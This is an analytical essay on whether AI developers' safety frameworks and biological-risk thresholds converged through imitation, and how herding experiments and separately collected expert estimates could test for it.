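Six companies published their first frameworks within about a week of each other in early February 2025. The signatories of the Seoul commitments had promised to publish by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. If each company had chosen a date at random in the 38 weeks between the summits, the chance of all six dates falling in the last two weeks would have been about 1 in 47 million.

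The timing is therefore not due to chance, and the deadline fully explains it. Six companies would have published just before the Paris summit whether they had assessed the risks for themselves or copied. The cluster is almost no evidence for either explanation, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

A company that published on the eve of the summit is unlikely to have based its thresholds on a framework released a few days earlier, because lawyers and executives at a large company need longer than that to approve a text. If the six copied, they probably either exchanged drafts or copied the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by October 2024. Microsoft's wording fits the second possibility, because its closest matches are all with those three frameworks.

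A deadline may also have encouraged borrowing. A company that left the work until December 2024 would have had two months to find threat models, experts and a defensible threshold, with three finished examples available online. But the pressure was limited, since several other signatories missed the deadline and still have no framework.

### Separate documents for regulators

In 2026 developers were under pressure from California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and could either rewrite their main framework to satisfy the new rules or publish a separate document. Anthropic referred to "separate compliance frameworks" in version 3.0 of its policy in February. OpenAI published a separate compliance document on 28 May, under the same title that Microsoft had given its main framework a year earlier. Google DeepMind hasn't published one, and Microsoft added the new material to its existing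 framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI explained the separation in similar ways. Anthropic wanted to keep its policy focused on its most important safety measures, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework its foundation and noted that the framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI may have got the idea of a separate compliance framework from Anthropic, but the law gives any developer a reason to write one. SB 53 requires companies to follow the framework they publish under it. A company that used its main framework for this purpose could turn its voluntary promises into legal obligations, so a cautious lawyer would probably recommend a second document. There were also only two obvious options, using the main framework or writing a separate one. If independent companies would choose each option half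 the time, and a follower would match its rival 90% of the time, the match between Anthropic and OpenAI is 1.8 times as likely under following as under independent choice. Google DeepMind's choice is slight evidence against a general habit of copying Anthropic.

Compliance documents also make agreement harder to count. OpenAI's biological threshold for novices now appears in two of its documents, so an analyst who treated them as two frameworks would count the same judgment twice.

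### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The third cluster is the hardest to explain away. Three companies in turn wrote that their safeguards might depend on what their competitors did.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes a narrow exception in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up its models so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version was much broader. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

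Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, because its safeguards protect society only if its rivals have them too. OpenAI followed in April, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, "provided that overall risk levels do not increase", as The Decoder put it. OpenAI also promised to confirm that the risks had really changed and to publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

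The clauses have the same purpose but different triggers. Anthropic's depended on what a rival's model could do, OpenAI's on a rival's release, and Google DeepMind's on the practices of the whole industry. Only Anthropic promised to lobby for regulation, and only OpenAI made the adjustment conditional on overall risk. These differences suggest that each company drafted its own clause, but a company can take an idea from a rival and write its own version.

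Whether the sequence shows imitation depends on how often companies would have added such a clause anyway. Suppose Google DeepMind and OpenAI each revise every eight months on average, and one revision in ten would add a competitor clause without any influence from Anthropic. Each company then has about a 7% chance of adding one within six months of October 2024, and the chance that both do is 0.5%. If half of all revisions would add one, the chance that both do is about 10%. Suppose the chance is 50% if they were following Anthropic. Both companies adding a clause is then nearly 100 times as likely with imitation as without it on the first assumption, and 5 times as likely on the second.

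The second assumption seems closer to the truth, because the companies had a strong common motive: none of them wants to pay for safeguards while a competitor takes its customers. That motive probably grew stronger during those months. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which had no published thresholds, released its powerful R1 model in January 2025, and The Decoder noted that OpenAI's revision came soon after reports that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it spent on safety testing. The order in which the clauses appeared is still some evidence of influence, but weaker evidence than it first seems.

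A competitor clause applies to what a company does after a model reaches a threshold, so two companies could set their thresholds independently and still lower their safeguards together. One company's use of its clause could also trigger another's. Suppose a developer without a framework releases a dangerous model, and OpenAI relaxes its safeguards in response. If Anthropic's 2024 clause were still in force, Anthropic would then have two rivals without equivalent safeguards and more reason to relax its own. The written thresholds could stay identical throughout. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should slow such a process, although each company would be judging its own contribution.

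It was also unclear how much OpenAI had to give up. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the framework's more sensible structure but complained that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

### Anthropic drops its pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this commitment, mainly because of what Anthropic called a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer, and that if the careful ones paused, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". By pausing, it would also lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. It acknowledged that this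 situation hadn't yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund report another reason. Crossing a threshold could force Anthropic into very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive to conclude that its models hadn't crossed one. Any developer with a similar rule has the same incentive, which could explain part of the agreement if several companies all report that their models are below a threshold.

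Version 3.0 reversed the role of competitors. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and might lower them if rivals did less. Under the new one, it starts with a more modest set that it promises to maintain whatever others do, and adds to it in three situations, which Anthropic sets out in an appendix:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model capable of automating or dramatically accelerating top-level research, and no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
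| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The last promise commits Anthropic to following its rivals in some circumstances. If its safeguards later resemble OpenAI's, the policy will be a good explanation. But Anthropic promises to match only safeguards that are a real improvement, so its adoption of one would still be some evidence that the safeguard is good, as long as Anthropic checks. The promise doesn't cover thresholds.

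Anthropic may itself have been following a rival. It now presents its strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't commit to adopting alone. Google DeepMind described its own safeguards in much the same way a year earlier. Both companies might have reached this position independently by thinking about competition, but analysts who assume that the first mover always influences the others wouldn't look for influence in the other direction.

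Williams and Freund expected Anthropic's change to affect other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on its policy. They worried that some would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They made this prediction within weeks of the change, before anyone could fit it to the outcome, which makes it useful. The clearest later event is evidence against it. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Its reasons concerned its own models, so it evidently wasn't following Anthropic. Anthropic has also continued to delay models when it thinks it should, as it did in November. Version 3.1 had clarified that it remained free to do so.

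Future matches may be even harder to interpret, because OpenAI wants companies to agree on standards. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a starting point. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. If developers agree, their identical thresholds will count as one negotiated opinion.

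### Testing analysts for herding

Economists have had more success detecting herding among financial analysts, who regularly publish forecasts and recommendations about the same companies. The economists' methods show what an outsider would need to test AI developers the same way.

Welch (2000), in *Herding among Security Analysts*, studied recommendations on a five-step scale from strong buy to strong sell. He estimated how often analysts moved from each rating to each of the others, then tested whether their moves tilted towards the prevailing consensus or towards other analysts' latest revisions. A revision influenced the next two analysts to revise, apparently because it contained fresh information. The consensus also influenced analysts, but no more strongly when it later turned out to be right. If analysts had been following the consensus because it was well informed, they should have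 followed it more closely when it was correct, so Welch's result suggests that they were herding on little information.

*Who Herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) tests whether analysts also herd when they forecast companies' earnings. Analysts who read the same news will make similar forecasts without copying, so the test has to distinguish herding from shared information. Suppose the consensus forecast is $1.00 a share and an analyst predicts $1.10. If $1.10 is her best guess, actual earnings should be above it about as often as below it. If she believed $1.20 but moved her forecast towards the consensus, earnings will be above $1.10 more than half the time. If she exaggerated her disagreement, they will be below it more than half the time. Shared news doesn't bias the test, because her best guess already takes it into account.

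They found that, on average, analysts exaggerated, moving their forecasts too far from the consensus in the direction of their own information. This is the opposite of herding. It needn't contradict Welch, since analysts are rewarded differently for recommendations and earnings forecasts. The finding also means that a group whose forecasts look alike may be trying to stand out. AI developers may sometimes do the same. Meta presented its "outcomes-led approach" as an alternative to its competitors' thresholds, and a company that wants to seem original has a reason to overstate how much it differs.

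Both tests depend on knowing the outcome. Welch could look up how share prices moved after a recommendation, and Bernhardt and colleagues could compare each forecast with the earnings a company reported a few months later. No later report will reveal the correct threshold for biological weapons. A catastrophe might show that a threshold was too high, but years without one wouldn't show that it was right.

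A separate problem is that there are few revisions to study. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have revised their main frameworks twelve times between them. Suppose an analyst could classify each revision as moving towards the rivals' thresholds or away from them, and that independent companies would move towards them half the time. At the usual 5% level of significance, at least ten of the twelve revisions would have to move towards the rivals for the analyst to conclude that the companies herd. If herding companies moved towards their rivals 60% of the time, the test would detect the herding only 8% of the time. If they did so 75% of the time, the test would still miss it about three times in five.

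The analyst would need about 150 revisions to detect the 60% tendency four times out of five. At the pace since September 2023, the three companies would take about 40 years to produce them. The existing evidence is also weaker than the count of twelve suggests, because two of Anthropic's eight revisions left its thresholds unchanged. The same drafters probably worked on several of Anthropic's other six, so the remaining ten aren't fully separate observations. Including the other developers would add few revisions, since most have published only one or two versions.

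## Experiments on copied judgment and separate elicitation

Companies revise their frameworks too rarely for outsiders to test for herding, and nobody can observe what a company would have written if it had never read a rival's framework. Experimenters, by contrast, decide what evidence each person gets and whose answers each person sees, and they usually know the right answer.

### Guessing the urn

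In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested whether people ignore their own evidence to follow those who chose before them, as the theory of cascades predicts. An experimenter secretly picked one of two urns. One contained two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other contained one "a" and two "b". Six people took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. Each person knew the earlier guesses but not which balls the others had drawn. A correct guess earned $2.

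One ball puts the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of the urn where its letter is more common, so after two matching guesses, one ball with the other letter does not change which urn is the better bet. In 56 rounds, it was a better bet to follow the earlier guesses, and cascades formed in 41 of those rounds.

If everyone after the second person copies the earlier guesses, six matching guesses leave the odds at 4 to 1, compared with 64 to 1 if all six people had announced the ball they drew.

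Later experimenters questioned whether Anderson and Holt's subjects were working out the odds. Huck and Oechssler (1999) ran a follow-up experiment, reported in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, and found little evidence that people do this. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their subjects' choices much better. In many rounds this rule and a correct calculation lead to the same guess, so people can look like careful reasoners when they are just following their own signal.

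If people trust their own evidence more than the theory assumes, their agreement is stronger evidence. Suppose that, from the third person on, half of those whose ball contradicts the earlier guesses still follow their own draw. Six matching guesses would then make the odds about 10 to 1, higher than in a full cascade but far below 64 to 1. A company that has spent months on its own threat analysis might be just as reluctant to abandon it.

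People can also all make the same choice without being in a cascade, if someone with strong enough contrary evidence would still have chosen differently. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two cases by finding out what subjects believed as well as what they chose. A developer could similarly be asked what research result would have led it to a different threshold. If it can't name one, it probably didn't use its research to choose.

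### Estimates that converge

A company setting a threshold can move part of the way towards a rival's, which a choice between two urns doesn't allow. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied this kind of movement in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 (the answer is 198). The students sat in isolated cubicles, in 12 groups of 12, and answered each question five times in a row. Between rounds, they saw their group's average answer for two of the questions, every member's answers for another two, and no information about others' answers for the remaining two. They earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

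In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students' estimates became much less spread out when they saw other people's answers, but the group as a whole did not become significantly more accurate. The estimates also shifted so that the truth lay nearer the edge of their range. The researchers scored each group from 6, if half the estimates lay on each side of the truth, to 0, if the truth lay outside the range. Groups that saw others' answers scored about one point lower than groups that didn't, yet their members became more confident.

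The psychologist Simon Farrell objected that seeing other people's answers had made the individual students more accurate. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed, but argued that the group could still be worse off. They explained that individuals' average squared error equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the estimates. If the group's error stays the same while the variance shrinks, individuals must become more accurate on average.

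Suppose the right answer is 100 and four people guess 60, 80, 90 and 130, which average 90. After seeing one another's guesses, they revise them to 85, 88, 92 and 95, which also average 90. All four guesses are now closer to the right answer, and their average squared error has fallen from 750 to about 115. But an outsider who sees only the revised guesses would think 100 unlikely, whereas the original guesses would have made it seem quite possible. Similarly, a company that moves its threshold towards a rival's might improve it while making the whole set of thresholds less informative.

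Other experiments have found that influence helps the group. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reanalysed four datasets, covering 2,885 people, to explain why the results conflict. It found that the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed and how concentrated influence is in a few people. Influence over safety frameworks seems fairly concentrated, since most of them acknowledge or resemble a few early documents. But nobody knows whether those documents set their thresholds too high or too low, so we can't tell from this result whether following them helped.

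### From students to companies

The finding most likely to apply to AI developers is that close agreement is poor evidence of accuracy once people have seen each other's answers. Lorenz and colleagues found this effect even though participants saw only numbers, had no discussion and got no reward for conforming. AI developers do have reasons to conform. The effect was also weaker on easier questions, and setting a threshold for biological weapons is not easy.

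The size of the effect in the urn experiment doesn't apply to AI developers. The students couldn't look anything up, whereas a developer can spend months consulting biologists and running tests, and might discover that the first mover was wrong. But every student had some evidence of their own, a ball from the urn. A small developer with no biologists may have none, in which case its copying doesn't hide any evidence.

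There is also only one group of developers. Lorenz and colleagues could compare groups that saw others' answers with groups that didn't, and had 24 combinations of group and question for each condition. No set of AI companies has written thresholds in isolation for comparison.

### Asking people separately first

Some methods for collecting expert estimates are designed to limit this kind of influence. In the Delphi method, experts answer privately and give reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and privately answer again. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also begins and ends with private estimates, but experts discuss their differences in between. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings without pushing anyone towards a consensus, and the organisers average the final estimates.

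*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA to estimate how much models at different capability levels would help attackers. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for their own model of cyberattacks and want IDEA estimates to replace them.

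The change in an expert's estimate between the private rounds measures how much the others influenced it. If an expert first says 20%, the others average 10%, and the expert then says 14%, the expert has moved 6 of the 10 points, or 60% of the way. A score of 0% means the expert ignored the others, and 100% means the expert adopted their average. A logarithmic scale works better for very small probabilities, because an expert who moves from 1% to 0.1% when the others say 0.01% has gone 91% of the way in percentage points but only half of the way in factors of ten.

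Part of the gap may not come from influence, because people also change their minds when they think again. An organiser can estimate this part with a comparison group that answers twice but sees nothing in between. *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds* instead had participants privately estimate the prices of paintings, discuss some of the paintings in groups of five, and then revise all their estimates. The changes on undiscussed paintings show how much people would have moved without a discussion.

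Even then, the gap doesn't show whether an expert learned something or just gave way. An organiser could show one group of experts only the others' numbers and a second group only the others' reasons. A shift towards the others' estimates would look more like learning in the group that saw reasons, and more like deference or conformity in the group that saw numbers.

The first answers may not be fully independent either. In the Zurich experiment, students seemed to give less varied first estimates when they knew others would see them, and Lorenz and colleagues suggest the students may have wanted to avoid standing out. Experts on a Delphi panel have also usually read the same reports beforehand.

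### What experts say when asked separately

No study seems to have asked experts to write capability thresholds separately. The closest is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which invited 379 experts in September and October 2024. The 166 who took part rated their agreement with up to 98 statements. They generally agreed that thresholds need a justification and that AI companies shouldn't set them alone, but they were divided on what the justification should be and how many tiers there should be. The possible foundations included threat models, uplift studies with human participants, and a prior decision about how much risk is acceptable, and these could easily lead to different thresholds.

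Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). They asked respondents for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range.

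Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, after seeing each other's forecasts and the results of the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range became much narrower. Thirty kept their answer, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The change between rounds doesn't isolate the influence of the other forecasts, because respondents saw them together with the trial results.

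The same survey gives a reason not to trust separate answers too much, because respondents made the same kind of mistake without copying each other. Before the results came out, the median respondent expected 27% of novices with language models to complete all the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The median virologist expected 40%, so the people with the most relevant knowledge seem to have been furthest off, although the groups were too small to be sure.

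46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top forecasters answered a similar question in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most respondents hadn't expected AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so.

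*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives one author's estimate that AI might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave estimates with similar medians. Their agreement is weaker evidence than separate estimates would be, because the report they were reviewing already contained an answer.

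*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger Delphi study, run in late 2025, which recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. For each danger they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths). After each round they saw histograms and anonymous reasons. On average, they gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took extra precautions. After three rounds, they still differed sharply on how likely catastrophe was. Because the survey filled in each person's previous answers, which made them easy to leave unchanged, comparing rounds might understate how much the experts influenced one another.

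Surveys about extinction show a similar spread. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Published biological thresholds look far more uniform than this. The comparison is imperfect, because people who disagree about how likely an attack is can still agree about who would carry it out. But a company's view of the risk should affect how much help it tolerates from its models. Suppose two companies both want to keep the annual risk of a major outbreak at or below 2%. If one thinks the risk without AI is 0.005%, it could accept a model that multiplied the risk by 400. If the other thinks it is 1%, it could accept only a doubling. Both could describe their limit as "significant" help. So the thresholds may look alike partly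 because of copying and partly because companies use the same words for very different limits.

### A test with separate teams

To see what thresholds people set when they judge separately, researchers could recruit several teams, each with a biologist, a security specialist and someone who understands AI testing. Every team would get the same evidence, including the history of attempted biological attacks, accounts of what has stopped attackers, and the uplift studies, but no safety frameworks. Working without contact, each team would write the threshold at which a model needs stronger safeguards and explain its reasons. People who didn't know which team had written which threshold would then classify the answers.

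| Feature | Choices open to a team | What developers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | No scientific training, general technical training, an advanced biology degree, or an organised group with money | Mostly people short of expert skill; Google DeepMind specifies few resources instead |
| Baseline | The tools of 2021, 2022 or 2023, current tools, or a world without generative AI | OpenAI 2021; Anthropic 2023, until it dropped the baseline; Amazon and Meta current tools; Google DeepMind no generative AI |
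| Trigger | A described ability, a measured success rate, or an amount of expected harm | Usually an ability qualified by a word such as "significant", and no number |

The results would replace some invented numbers. One is the assumption that 60% of independent developers would choose attackers with some technical training, which made a match on that choice favour copying by 1.5 to 1. If 6 of 10 teams chose that attacker, the true share could plausibly be from 26% to 88%, and the ratio from 1.0 to 3.4. With 18 of 30 teams, the ratio's range would narrow to 1.2–2.2, so the test needs many teams to be useful.

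In a second round, half the teams could be chosen at random to read OpenAI's threshold, which uses a 2021 baseline, while the other half read Anthropic's earlier one, which uses 2023. All the teams could then revise their own thresholds. Because the assignment was random, teams moving towards the year they had read would mean that the text was influencing them regardless of its merits.

Researchers should also check whether the teams' thresholds are clear enough to be applied consistently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that thresholds be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed them. Researchers could test this by giving several evaluators each threshold and the same test results for an imaginary model. If the evaluators disagreed about whether the model had crossed a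 threshold, similar wording from two teams would be weak evidence that the teams agreed.

The evidence file can also steer teams towards an answer. Hong and colleagues recruited novices, most of them undergraduates, so a team that reads their trial will think about undergraduates. Some teams should therefore get a file without the uplift studies.

The main weakness is that most qualified people have already read the frameworks. Nearly all biosecurity specialists who follow AI have seen the phrase "non-expert uplift" or something like it, and many have advised the companies. Teams of these specialists would tend to reproduce the published thresholds, so a match could reflect either copying or independent judgment. If the teams chose different thresholds despite having read the published ones, that would be much better evidence that separate judgment doesn't lead to the published thresholds.

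Researchers could instead recruit people from neighbouring fields, such as veterinary virologists, retired weapons inspectors and nuclear safety engineers. They could ask everyone what they had read and compare people who had read the frameworks with people who hadn't. But those who hadn't would usually also know less about AI, which could explain any difference between the groups.

Language models aren't a good substitute for the missing people. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers', and newer models agreed more closely than older ones. Recent models were probably also trained on the frameworks. A model trained only on text from before September 2023 would avoid that problem, but a hundred copies of it would still give roughly one opinion.
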